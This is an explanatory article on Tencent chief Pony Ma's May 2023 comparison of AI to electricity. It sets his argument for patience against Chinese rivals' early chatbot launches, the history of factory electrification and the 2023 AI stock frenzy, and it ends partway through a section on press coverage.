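# Pony Ma's 2023 comparison of AI to the invention of electricity

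## What Ma said at the May 2023 shareholder meeting

Ma Huateng, known in English as Pony Ma, is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies. At its annual shareholder meeting on 17 May 2023, he reportedly answered a question about ChatGPT and AI by comparing AI to the invention of electricity. In the same answer he said that Tencent was in no hurry to finish its own AI products, which is a little odd for a chief executive who sees so large an opportunity in AI.

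Tencent began in Shenzhen in 1998, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. Its best-known product is the messaging app Weixin, called WeChat internationally. Tencent (2023) reported 1.319 billion combined monthly users for the two at the end of March 2023. Games brought in about a third of the company's revenue, and it also sells advertising, payment services, cloud computing and video subscriptions. Search, the business that chatbots most obviously threaten, was never central to Tencent.

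### The months before the meeting

The American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to China Daily's *Is ChatGPT a high-tech breakthrough?* ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. It is built on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Chinese companies hurried to build their own. In late February, Wenhui Bao (2023), a Shanghai newspaper, listed Baidu, Alibaba, JD, Huawei and NetEase among the firms that had confirmed work on similar products. Tencent said only that it had plans in the field and that its research was moving ahead in an orderly way. By that summer, about 100 Chinese companies had entered generative AI within six months, according to Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in the university's *Progress in generative AI lauded*.

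Tencent did have a project, which TMTPost's *Tencent Said to Launch ChatGPT-Like Project Led by Chief Scientist* described on 27 February under the name HunyuanAide. It led to the Hunyuan family of models. A month after that report, Tang Daosheng, who ran the cloud business, confirmed that Tencent was developing a chatbot. Asked whether it was for WeChat and QQ, Tencent's older messaging service, or for business clients, Tang answered "both", according to TechNode's *Tencent confirms it is developing ChatGPT rival* (2023). But when Ma spoke in May, Hunyuan was still unreleased, while Baidu had shown its chatbot in March and Alibaba had announced one in April. Tencent (2023) said in its second-quarter results that it was still "refining" the model, and unveiled it in September.

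The rules were also unsettled. On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI. The draft would require companies to submit a security assessment before offering such a service to the public, and would make them responsible for the content their products generated and the lawfulness of their training data. Meyer (2023), in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, saw the draft as a chance to reconsider the six-month moratorium on AI then under debate. At the same time, state media were trying to temper enthusiasm for AI. Gordon (2023), in *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I*, reported their warning on the day Alibaba said it would add its chatbot to all its services.

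Public comment on the draft closed on 10 May, a week before Tencent's meeting, and the regulator did not issue final rules until July. Any company that opened a chatbot to the Chinese public that May would have done so without knowing the final terms. That would have been a respectable reason to wait, but nobody reported Ma giving it as one of his reasons.

### The remarks

Ma began by saying that Tencent had first seen AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity for the internet industry, but on further thought it looked like one that comes once in several hundred years, comparable to the industrial revolution that brought electricity. He said that internet companies had all built up experience in AI and that Tencent was also working hard on it. But the company still had some thinking to do and saw no need to finish early.

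Ma then said, in the example that people remember, that bringing out the light bulb a month sooner does not matter much over the long span of an industrial revolution. He said it was more important to do solid work on the underlying algorithms, computing power and data, and most important to work on application scenarios, the concrete uses in which a model does something people want. He added that some companies were in too much of a rush, apparently to lift their share prices, and that this had never been Tencent's style. He does not name those companies in any of the published versions.

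The closest available text to Ma's Chinese wording is a short item by the Hong Kong news service AAStocks, which the brokerage uSMART republished as *騰訊(00700.HK)馬化騰:集團埋頭研發AI但不急於完成* (2023). Its key phrases, in the traditional characters used in Hong Kong, are as follows.

| Chinese | Literal translation |
|---|---|
| 十年不遇 | not met with in ten years |
| 幾百年不遇 | not met with in several hundred years |
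| 類似發明電的工業革命 | similar to the industrial revolution that invented electricity |
| 早一個月把電燈泡拿出來 | to bring out the electric light bulb one month earlier |
| 算法、算力和數據 | algorithms, computing power and data |
| 場景落地 | scenarios landing on the ground, that is, uses put into practice |
| 提振股價 | to lift the share price |

### What the translations changed

The two most widely circulated English versions of Ma's remarks are TMTPost's *Pony Ma*, published on 19 May, and Deng and Jiang's South China Morning Post article, *China's Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*. TMTPost's version is fuller. The two agree on the substance, and all but one of their differences are small.

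The exception is the time span. Deng and Jiang quote Ma as calling AI a "once-in-a-century opportunity", while TMTPost has "every few hundred years" in its article and "Once-in-a-Century" in its headline. "Once in several hundred years" is the better rendering. The slip is understandable, because translators routinely translate the Chinese stock expression 百年不遇 ("not met with in a hundred years") as "once in a century", but Ma was stretching that expression. The longer span matters to his claim because a once-in-a-century technology has several rivals within living memory, including the computer and the internet, whereas "several hundred years" leaves almost nothing comparable to AI except industrialisation.

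The comparison with electricity is also looser in Chinese than in most English headlines. In a literal reading, Ma compared AI to an industrial revolution and mentioned electricity to identify which one. The light bulb is then an example of a single product within that revolution. English readers who see only "AI is like the invention of electricity" may picture one discovery at one moment, which makes the light bulb example harder to follow.

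The English versions also omit part of the last item on Ma's list. They give "use cases" and "the application scenario", but the Chinese phrase includes the verb 落地, "to land", which Chinese business people use for getting a plan to work in practice. Ma seems to have been emphasizing putting uses into service, which is harder than thinking of them.

Reports differ on how strongly Ma criticized other firms. In the AAStocks item, some firms' haste "may" be meant to lift their share prices. In TMTPost, "many companies" are "seemingly" driven by that motive. In the version that Deng and Jiang quote, a lot of companies are, without qualification, "trying to boost their share prices". The AAStocks text is a paraphrase, so its milder tone could be the editor's. Readers can't tell from these retellings how harsh Ma meant to be, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the bluntest one.

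"Generative AI" is also an interpretation. Ma was asked about ChatGPT and AI, and his reported answer uses 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". Given the question, he surely had systems like ChatGPT in mind, and Deng and Jiang reasonably frame his caution as being about generative AI products. But his claim about several hundred years, as worded, is about AI in general.

### Where the words come from

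All three texts go back to one report in The Paper (Thepaper.cn), a digital newspaper based in Shanghai. TMTPost credits it, as do Deng and Jiang, but only the AAStocks item mentions that The Paper relied on unnamed sources. The three texts therefore provide only one account of Ma's remarks, which The Paper got secondhand.

Tencent does not seem to have published a transcript. Its formal record, *Poll Results for the 2023 Annual General Meeting* (2023), lists the votes on routine business (the accounts, a dividend, two directors, the auditor, and permission to issue and buy back shares) and does not mention AI. It confirms that the meeting took place on Wednesday 17 May, as Deng and Jiang report; TMTPost says Thursday, which would have been 18 May. The record also states that all directors attended, in person or by electronic means.

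The part of Ma's reported remarks about patience has good support, because Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had been saying the same thing on the record since March. In the South China Morning Post's *Tencent eyes its own ChatGPT-style service for super app WeChat*, he said the company would try to "do it right rather than do it in a rush". *Tencent Developing ChatGPT-like Chatbots, Will It Become a New Growth Point?* (Zhang, 2023) quotes him on laying "a good foundation" before chasing speed, which is close to Ma's point about algorithms, computing power and data.

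The electricity comparison has no such backing in Tencent's statements from that spring, and The Paper is the only source for it. There is no particular reason to doubt the report, since the phrasing is specific and a little eccentric, as spoken remarks tend to be. Ma also rarely speaks for himself in public. Pekingnology's *Pony Ma explains his "CBS" vision for Tencent* introduced an essay of his as a "rare, first-person account", so a newspaper had every incentive to write down what he said. It is sensible to treat the gist as reliable and the exact words as approximate.

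### What Tencent said officially that day

On the day of the meeting, Tencent published its first-quarter results, which described AI in much more restrained terms. In the release, Ma expected AI "to be a growth multiplier" that would help the company serve users, customers and society. This was corporate phrasing. Tencent had already used the term in March, as Asia News Network's *Tencent sees AI ‘multiplier’ amid profit rebound* (2023) shows, and its stock-exchange filing of 17 May (Tencent, 2023) repeated the whole sentence without attributing it to Ma. A multiplier enlarges businesses that already exist, whereas Ma's comparison treated electricity as part of an event that remade the whole economy. He may well have believed both things, but investors who read only the official documents would have seen only the more modest claim.

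Tencent's revenue rose 11% from a year earlier to RMB 150 billion (US$21.8 billion). TMTPost's *Tencent Sales Return Double-Digit Increase as AI Bets Aim to Boost Growth* describes this as the first double-digit growth since the third quarter of 2021. Profit attributable to shareholders rose 10% to RMB 25.8 billion. On the company's preferred measure, which excludes certain one-time and non-cash items, it rose 27% to RMB 32.5 billion.

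Capital expenditure, the spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres, by contrast fell 37% to RMB 4.4 billion. That was about 3% of revenue and only slightly more than the roughly RMB 4 billion Tencent spent on share buybacks that quarter. A single quarter proves little, because equipment orders are irregular. But Tencent had RMB 370.5 billion in total cash, so it was not short of money for chips, and it was not yet spending as though AI would bring a change on the scale of electrification.

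Lau gave more detail on Tencent's earnings call that evening (Tencent, 2023). The surviving transcript is machine-made and in places credits his answers to James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, but TMTPost's same-day report confirms that Lau made the main points on AI. He expected every large company to have its own foundation model and many start-ups to build others. Lau said Hunyuan was "making good progress". Tencent was collecting training data from across the internet and adding high-quality Chinese material, some of it from its own content services. Its new computing cluster, announced in April, used Nvidia's H800 chips. Chips were scarce and everybody was "clamoring for allocation", but Lau thought that anyone who wanted to build a foundation model would get them in time.

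He also explained why the company felt safe. In his view, AI could disrupt services that connect users to machines, such as search, but not Tencent's core services, which connect people to each other. Those services stood to gain from cheaper and better content.

Lau was relaxed about regulation. He said the industry had to have rules and that this was not peculiar to China, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for them earlier that week. The transcript has Lau calling the Chinese government "supportive of regulation, but the industry has to be regulated", which makes little sense. TMTPost reported the phrase as "supportive of innovations", and Lau used nearly those words a few sentences later. He also pointed to a Politburo meeting on 28 April at which President Xi Jinping had encouraged the leading platform companies to innovate.

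One analyst asked directly for news of Hunyuan's launch. Lau discussed the model, the data, the training and the chips, but did not give a launch date.

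## Ma's case for building without haste

Lau could leave the launch date open because, on Ma's view, the date did not matter much. Ma's reasons take up only a few sentences in the published reports, but they add up to an argument:

1. AI is a change on the scale of industrialisation, so its effects will unfold over generations.
2. Over so long a period, a lead of one month counts for very little.
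3. What lasts is the foundation (algorithms, computing power and data) and, even more, the uses that people find for it.
4. A company should therefore work on those things and bring out its products when they are ready.

The last step is much easier for Tencent than for most companies, because it had more than a billion users and a profitable business that did not depend on winning the chatbot race. A start-up with one product and a year's cash could accept the rest of the argument and still have to release at once. TMTPost reported that at the same meeting, while talking about how to run a company, Ma said excellent companies concentrate on their strengths and do not waste energy on fields where others are more expert. That fits well with building on WeChat, but less well with developing a foundation model, where others were plainly ahead.

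### What the argument takes for granted

Ma was assuming, above all, that a late entrant can still catch up. That depends on whether a lead grows over time. If two companies improve at the same pace, the one that starts a month later stays a month behind, which matters little after twenty years. But suppose early users give the leader feedback and revenue that let it grow faster. Two companies of equal size, one growing 5% a month and the other 4%, will differ by a factor of about 1.8 after five years, and the gap will keep widening. So the length of industrial revolutions isn't enough to support Ma's case. He also needs some reason to think that leads in AI don't reinforce themselves.

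He picked a convenient unit, too. Hunyuan came out about six months after Baidu's chatbot, not one.

The argument also depends on Tencent being able to find faults in its products without releasing them to the public. It could do this to some extent. TechNode's *Tencent to launch AI model later this year* (2023) reported in August that the company had been testing Hunyuan on services such as cloud computing and search. Such tests expose many faults, but a company's own staff and services are a poor guide to what a billion outside users will type.

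### Algorithms, computing power and data

A foundation model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely. This is repeated an enormous number of times. The data are the texts, images and other material that the model learns from. The algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for adjusting it. Computing power is the capacity to do the arithmetic for training and, later, for answering users.

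Developers use the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, which is a fair guess for the H800 chips in Tencent's new cluster, 1,000 chips would finish in about 35 days and 500 chips in about 70.

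A month's delay can therefore come from a shortage of chips alone, and a company that later buys more can make up the lost time, which helps Ma's case. The same formula shows why a shortage of one ingredient limits the others. A developer with few chips must shrink the model or leave data unused, while one with plenty of chips but little good text ends up training the model on the same material repeatedly, and the model learns less each time.

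Better algorithms get more out of both chips and data. Si (2024), in *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice*, credits the "mixture of experts" design with marked gains in the performance and efficiency of Chinese models. A model with this design uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so it can be very large without running in full at every step. Si works at Tencent's research institute and is hardly neutral about Tencent's Hunyuan model, which uses the design, but the design does save computation.

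Ma spoke of these ingredients as a foundation, but some last longer than others. Chips become outdated within a few years. Good algorithms spread to competitors through published papers and staff who change jobs, which helps latecomers at the expense of pioneers. Data that nobody else has may last the longest.

### Why Ma ranked uses above the rest

The reports do not give Ma's reason for calling application scenarios "more important", but he could have drawn one from Lau. Lau expected every large company to have its own foundation model, so having one would not distinguish Tencent from the others.

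Economists would give a more general reason. They class electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most industries and prompts further inventions in them. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes an influential account by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in which most such technologies open up opportunities "rather than offering complete, final solutions". Much of the value comes from what other people invent around the technology. *How They Won the Market* (Wengenroth, 1993) notes, for example, that electric motors could hardly compete with established steam power on energy costs, and had a chance only where they could do something that was hard to do with steam.

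Ma came close to the economists' view in a June 2025 preface. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, he wrote that AI advances through innovation, diffusion and further innovation, and that it spreads through easy-to-use products.

An assistant inside WeChat illustrates the ranking. Suppose a user asks it to book a table for four near the office, pay the deposit and tell the other three. Understanding the request depends on algorithms and data. Answering promptly depends on computing power, which remains a limit long after training ends because Tencent would have to handle about 15,000 requests a second if each of WeChat's 1.3 billion users sent one a day. But the assistant also needs a connection to the restaurant's booking system, a means of payment and access to the right chat. A competitor with a better model but none of these connections could only write a reply, and the user would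 still have to make the booking.

WeChat's existing reach has already helped Tencent with something much simpler than AI, sending earthquake warnings. Ma described how this came about in his preface to Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告2023* (its social value report for 2023). A product manager first thought telephone operators should send the warnings, but they would have had to adapt the service to many phone models, while WeChat already worked on all of them. The team opened a separate message channel in the app for a pilot in Sichuan, and it could reach 500,000 people in one second.

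The same reach makes mistakes more harmful. An assistant that pays the wrong restaurant, or sends a private message to the wrong group, would damage an app that people use all day. For Tencent, this is a better reason to wait than Ma's light bulb comparison. The company did eventually build a product of this kind. IMD, a Swiss business school, describes Hunyuan as powering the Yuanbao assistant within WeChat.

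Tencent has kept roughly to Ma's list since then. In a message in Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2023* (2024), Ma says Hunyuan is used in more than 600 business scenarios. The following year, Tang Daosheng announced a plan covering models, infrastructure, stores of business knowledge and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user (Zhang, 2025, *Tencent Focuses on LLMs, Agents, Infrastructure, and Knowledge Bases*). In April 2026, Tencent vice-president Li Qiang still described AI as an opportunity on par with the industrial revolution (Wang, 2026, *Tencent Cloud mulls AI-related growth*).

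### How electricity spread

The best-known study of electricity as a guide to later technologies is "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), by the Stanford economist Paul David. A dynamo is a generator. David wanted to explain why productivity growth had stayed low while computers became common, and he pointed out that electricity had gone through a similar period. Pethokoukis (2023) applied David's account to AI a few months before Ma spoke, in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

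Thomas Edison and the English inventor Joseph Swan both had working carbon-filament lamps in 1879. Swan showed his some months before Edison succeeded, and the two later merged their British businesses. Ma therefore seems to have been right on the narrow point that a slightly earlier light bulb mattered little. Edison's larger achievement was the system of generators, wires and meters that made the lamp useful.

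Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Adoption was then very slow. Pethokoukis, citing David's work, writes that by the turn of the century only 3% of homes had electric lighting and motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Steam still supplied about 80%. David and Wright put electricity's share of power in American manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

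The delay had a lot to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and the whole system turned all day even if only one machine was in use. The early adopters of electricity mostly replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shafts, so they saved little. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* says that until about 1910 many entrepreneurs considered electric drive and chose steam.

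The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one department without stopping the rest. But it rarely paid to scrap a usable steam-era factory, so most owners waited for a reason to build a new one. Power also became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, as large central stations replaced small plants.

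The productivity figures that Devine gives for American manufacturing, with 1879 as 100, follow the same pattern.

| Year | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1889 | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per hour rose by 72% in the ten years after 1919, compared with 87% over the previous forty. David and Wright find that total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital together, had grown by less than 1% a year in manufacturing for about three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

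David and Wright attribute the surge to a combination of electricity and changes in the labour market. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour scarce, and hourly industrial wages rose 50 to 70% faster than prices over about a decade, so employers had a strong reason to reorganise work even without electricity.

Even so, this history supports Ma on two points. Electricity took about forty years to transform manufacturing, and a month is a tiny part of that. The gains also went to those who reorganised work around the technology, which is close to what Ma meant by putting uses into practice. A company that only adds a chatbot to an app is like the factory owner who bought a motor but kept the shafts.

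### Where the comparison gives less help

Early suppliers of electricity could benefit even while factories gained slowly. Edison's lighting company encouraged customers to install motors because they would use its generators during the day, when few people needed light. Devine reports that the company foresaw large profits from this, and by late 1886 there were 250 motors of a new, more efficient type running in American cities. Those profits were only expected, but Edison's business became part of General Electric in 1892, and General Electric was one of the world's leading industrial companies for most of the next century. Being early was worth a good deal to the firm, even though Edison had made the large technical mistake of backing direct current, which lost to alternating current.

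Tencent resembles a factory owner when it puts AI into games, advertising or WeChat, and in those businesses it can wait for the technology to improve. But it also sells Hunyuan to other businesses through its cloud service, as a power company sells electricity, and the history of factories is little help in judging how long a power company can wait.

Britain is better evidence that latecomers can catch up. It built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to a follower's ability to adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. However, British manufacturing productivity never grew nearly as fast as American productivity did in the 1920s, when the United States widened its lead in output per worker. And because Britain was a country adopting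 a technology, its experience doesn't show that a company can enter late and take customers from an established supplier.

Ma's "several hundred years" also fits poorly with the economic literature. David and Wright cite a list of general-purpose technologies that includes steam, railways, electricity, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet. They suspect the list is too long, since history may not have been long enough for so many revolutions. But even a stricter list would include several from the past two centuries.

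David and Wright, the economic historians who made the comparison famous, thought it fair to use electricity to show that disappointment with computers was premature, but not to predict how fast computers would spread. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, David wrote that the comparison has many limitations if taken literally.

More recent writers disagree about whether AI will transform the economy as slowly as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the comparison, arguing that the change will take decades because people and organisations change slowly. Electric motors could not design better motors or the factories around them, but AI might be able to speed up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that AI with this ability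 could bring a century of technological progress in just a few years.

The second step of Ma's argument, that a short delay is trivial, would no longer hold if a century of progress took five years, because each month would contain twenty months' worth. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case where the obstacle is an organisation's habits, buildings or legal duties, but their case is weaker for the development of the models themselves, which is mostly software work that AI can increasingly do.

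### The "huge pain" preface

In his reported remarks at the meeting, Ma spoke of AI only as an opportunity. He was less optimistic in a preface published around August 2023 in Tencent's second annual report on "sustainable social value", its term for public-benefit work. According to the translation in Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances*, Ma wrote that the new wave of technology might greatly improve people's lives, but that such radical change "could also inflict huge pain". He wanted technology to be "people-centred" and called for "broad consensus, collaboration, and action".

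Readers could easily look for this passage in the wrong report, because the one with 2023 in its title came out in 2024. The first report in the series appeared in 2022, when Deng covered it in *Tencent boss Pony Ma pledges serve society despite slower business*. In his preface to the 2024 report, Ma writes about earthquake warnings and says that AI is having a revolutionary effect on society, but he does not repeat his warning against haste.

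The preface makes the comparison with industrialisation more complete, because industrialisation hurt many people before it made their descendants rich. David and Wright likewise expect major technological revolutions to have social and distributional consequences, and probably to require political adjustments. These consequences can be hard to foresee. Wengenroth notes that in the early years of electric drive, people hoped it would overcome centralised industry and revive small workshops. Within a few decades it was powering Henry Ford's assembly lines.

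In the translated passages, Ma does not say who would suffer or how. Tencent's later statements are a little more specific. Its *S Summit 2025* (2025) warned that AI "used poorly" could widen social gaps. The company also reported in April 2025 that it had signed a safety commitment drawn up by China's AI industry alliance.

Even if the pain comes from the speed of change, the preface strengthens the case for patience only slightly. By waiting, Tencent could avoid causing harm with its own unfinished products, but the change would arrive at almost the same speed if Baidu, Alibaba and OpenAI released theirs. That may be why Ma called for consensus and collaboration in the preface and used the light bulb comparison only with his shareholders.

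## The case for releasing early, and how the remarks were received

Baidu and Alibaba had both made a chatbot available to customers before Ma spoke, and their chief executives thought as highly of the opportunity as he did. Robin Li, co-founder and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's dominant search engine, also reasoned from the history of industrialisation. *Baidu’s Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Yu, 2023) is a translation of a speech he gave to developers early that year. Li showed a graph of world income per person over 2,000 years and credited the growth of the last 250 to technological revolutions. He expected deep learning, the method behind current AI models, to be the hallmark of the fourth. He concluded that a company has to get its products to customers and learn from them, whereas Ma took the same history to mean that a month hardly matters.

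### Li's argument from feedback

Li called his idea "feedback-driven innovation" and illustrated it with a Rubik's cube. He said a blind person turning a scrambled cube once a second would need 137 billion years to solve it, but only two and a half minutes if told after each turn whether the cube was closer to being solved. The first figure is, if anything, too low, because the cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, and trying one a second would take more than a trillion years. Li concluded that innovation "requires market entry and continuous feedback from users and customers".

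He added that technology development has no roadmap, "only a compass". This is the hardest of his arguments for Ma to answer, because Ma ranked application scenarios above everything else, and a company can't find them by thinking in private if nobody knows in advance which uses will work.

Chatbot developers get feedback from the questions people type, which show what users want and where the model fails. Some users rate the answers, and others rephrase a question and try again, which suggests that the first answer was poor. Developers typically also ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with that model.

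Li's cube analogy makes learning from user feedback look more reliable than it is, because the helper in his story always knows whether the last turn was a good one. Chatbot users know only whether they liked the answer, and they may like a confident falsehood. Extra feedback also becomes less useful as it accumulates. When a developer estimates how often users are satisfied, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses only halve it. A lead in users therefore helps most at the beginning, and later mainly with rare requests. Feedback alone probably would not give Baidu a lead that kept growing, but a lack of it could easily make a late product's first year worse than it needed to be.

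### Ernie Bot and Tongyi Qianwen

Baidu launched Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023. Li admitted that it was "not perfect" and attributed the timing to growing demand. Digitimes quotes him as saying, "Our partners have been hurrying us for the launch". He said users might find errors but that the model would improve quickly as they gave more feedback.

Baidu launched Ernie Bot cautiously. It played recorded conversations instead of giving a live demonstration and admitted only users with invitation codes. Business customers could apply for access through its cloud service, and more than 650 enterprises had joined the product's "ecosystem" since February, according to Baidu's announcement on TMCnet (2023). Baidu did not open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August, about a week before Tencent unveiled Hunyuan. Baidu was therefore almost six months ahead of Tencent in showing a product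 and learning from selected users, but its lead in serving the general public was much shorter.

Investors reacted badly. Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed 6.4% lower, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu's Stock Slumps After Internet Firm Asks Users to Test ChatBot Ernie*, and Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*, put the loss at $3 billion. A scathing Chinese commentary, 牧歌 (2023), in *文心一言,一场中国男足式的发布会*, compared the event to watching the national men's football team, who disappointed even though they were expected to lose. It also repeated a popular joke that Baidu could lift its shares only by announcing that the Li on stage had been Ernie Bot in disguise.

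Li maintained his position. On 4 May he told an internal meeting that a company can buy computing power but has to build its own capacity to innovate, according to *李彦宏内部讲话* (2023), an item from Tencent's news service. On 16 May, the day before Tencent's shareholder meeting, Baidu published results in which Li planned to put Ernie Bot gradually into all its businesses and build a new ecosystem around it. Online marketing brought in RMB 16.6 billion of Baidu's RMB 31.1 billion in revenue that quarter, according to 彭's *百度一季度净利57亿元 同比增近五成* (2023). Waiting would have been riskier for Baidu because much of that marketing revenue depended on people continuing to use its search engine.

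Daniel Zhang, then chairman and chief executive of the e-commerce group Alibaba, announced Tongyi Qianwen on 11 April. The name roughly means "truth from a thousand questions". Zhang spoke of a "technological watershed moment" and said that in 10 to 20 years people would look back and realise "we were all on the same starting line". The Irish Times' *Alibaba chief hails ‘tech watershed’ as group unveils ChatGPT challenger* (2023) also quotes him on "seizing these future opportunities". Alibaba would add the model first to its office software and smart speakers.

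Like Ma, Zhang was imagining how the present would look from decades away. The starting line is an odd image for a company in a hurry, but it implied that nobody had fallen behind yet. That suited Alibaba, which people saw as a relatively late entrant itself, according to Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Unveils 'Chatbot'... Chinese Government Announces 'Regulations'*.

Zhang's practical reason for acting was the cloud business, which he had taken over in December. Its annual revenue growth had slowed to 3% in the last quarter of 2022, and it was barely profitable. Yicai Global's *Alibaba to Embed Its New ChatGPT-like Chatbot Across Its Platforms* (2023) reports that he offered businesses access to the model and let them fine-tune it (train it further for their own needs) so that they could advance AI together.

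Both products made mistakes that were easy to criticize. When a user asked Tongyi Qianwen how to stir-fry reinforced concrete, it gave a recipe that included slicing the concrete into small pieces. Ernie Bot recommended garlic, onions and peppers. ChatGPT replied that concrete is not edible. The first two answers embarrassed the companies behind them, but they also illustrate Li's point, because an internal tester might never have thought of the question.

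### Other reasons to start early

Economists have a longer list of advantages for early entrants than Li and Zhang gave. The list in Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's "First-Mover Advantages" (1988) includes technical leadership, first claim on scarce resources and the cost to customers of changing supplier.

The last of these fits Zhang's offer, though he did not describe it that way. A business that fine-tunes a model on Alibaba's cloud also connects it to its own software and trains its staff to use it. Suppose moving to Tencent would cost RMB 2 million and save RMB 500,000 a year. The customer would gain only if the saving lasted more than four years, and few would count on that in such a young market. Still, the lock-in comes more from the stored data and connected software than from the model, which a customer can often replace with modest changes.

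In mid-June, only about a month after Ma's remarks, Tencent's cloud division launched models for business customers in ten industries, including finance and tourism, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Hunyuan AI Large Model Starts Internal Testing*.

Recruitment is a weaker reason to release early. Good engineers may prefer a company whose system people already use, and few experienced ones were available in 2023. But a successful hire does not guarantee a lasting lead, as an example from Li's May speech shows. He recalled that Baidu had bid in 2013 for the team of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and two of his students. Google paid over $40 million more and won, but one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later left to help found OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. A latecomer can also hire experienced researchers. Zheng and Liao's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term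 Game’* notes that by June 2026 Tencent's chief AI scientist was a former OpenAI researcher.

Companies also learn by running a service. In many industries, the cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total past output doubles. If that figure were 20%, a company that had answered eight times as many requests as a competitor would have about half the competitor's cost per answer. According to *百度CTO王海峰:大模型加速产业智能化* (刘 and 李, 2023), Baidu's technology chief, Wang Haifeng, said in November 2023 that Ernie Bot had 70 million users. He also said that since the March launch, the efficiency of Baidu's training algorithms had risen to 3.6 times its earlier level, and inference, the work of producing answers, had improved more than fiftyfold. Baidu would surely have achieved some of this without users, but a company paying to answer millions of them has a strong reason to find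 savings.

Li later gave up part of the argument for speed. In an internal speech in September 2024, he said being ahead of competitors in time was not important and market share was the key, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024).

### The charge about share prices

Ma had reason for his suspicion that companies were hurrying to lift their share prices. Chinese AI shares rose steeply in early 2023, often with little to justify the rise.

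| Company | Rise in share price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Haitian Ruisheng | 217% | 2023 to about 8 February |
| Hanwang Technology | 129% | same |
| CloudWalk | 128% | same |
| TRS | 66% | same |
| 360 Security | 139% | 1 February to 10 April |
| iFlytek | 45% | same |

The first four figures are from Reuters' *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023), and the last two are from Zhang's *China AI Stocks Tumble in Shanghai, Shenzhen on Bubble Warning* (2023). The buying was also very concentrated. UBS's *Are generative AI bots bullish on China AI tech stocks?* reports that speculative bets on AI-related technology shares made up 40 to 50% of total market turnover in March. The fund managers behind it stayed out of the buying.

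As early as February, the Shanghai stock exchange questioned CloudWalk and Haitian Ruisheng about the surge, and both replied that their business was unrelated to ChatGPT, Caixin Global (2023) reported. That week the Securities Times ran a front-page editorial recalling earlier crazes for 5G and virtual reality. On 10 April the state-run Economic Daily cited "signs of a valuation bubble" and urged regulators to crack down on share-price manipulation, according to Bloomberg's *China AI Stocks Sink on Call for Beijing to Rein In Bubble*. iFlytek and 360 Security fell by the daily limit of 10%.

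Talk of AI could move share prices that spring, but that is weak evidence of why any company released a product. Shares in Haitian Ruisheng and CloudWalk more than doubled while both companies denied any connection with ChatGPT, and Baidu's shares fell on the day it showed its chatbot. The evidence also doesn't show which companies Ma meant. Tencent's own shares rose on 15 May and opened about 2% higher on 16 May, the morning after a cloud executive said that the company was working on a large model and exploring applications with customers. Gelonghui's *港股異動丨騰訊跳空高開2%,正內部探索應用大模型+5月17日公佈業績* also mentions the results due on 17 May, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to AI.

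### What the press made of it

TMTPost put both halves of Ma's message in its headline, calling AI a "Once-in-a-Century Chance for Internet" and adding "But Some Firms are Too Hasty". This made the remarks a story about rivals as much as about technology. Deng and Jiang went further and divided China's technology bosses into a cautious camp, with Ma and Charles Zhang of the news portal Sohu, and a camp pushing products out, with Li and Daniel Zhang.

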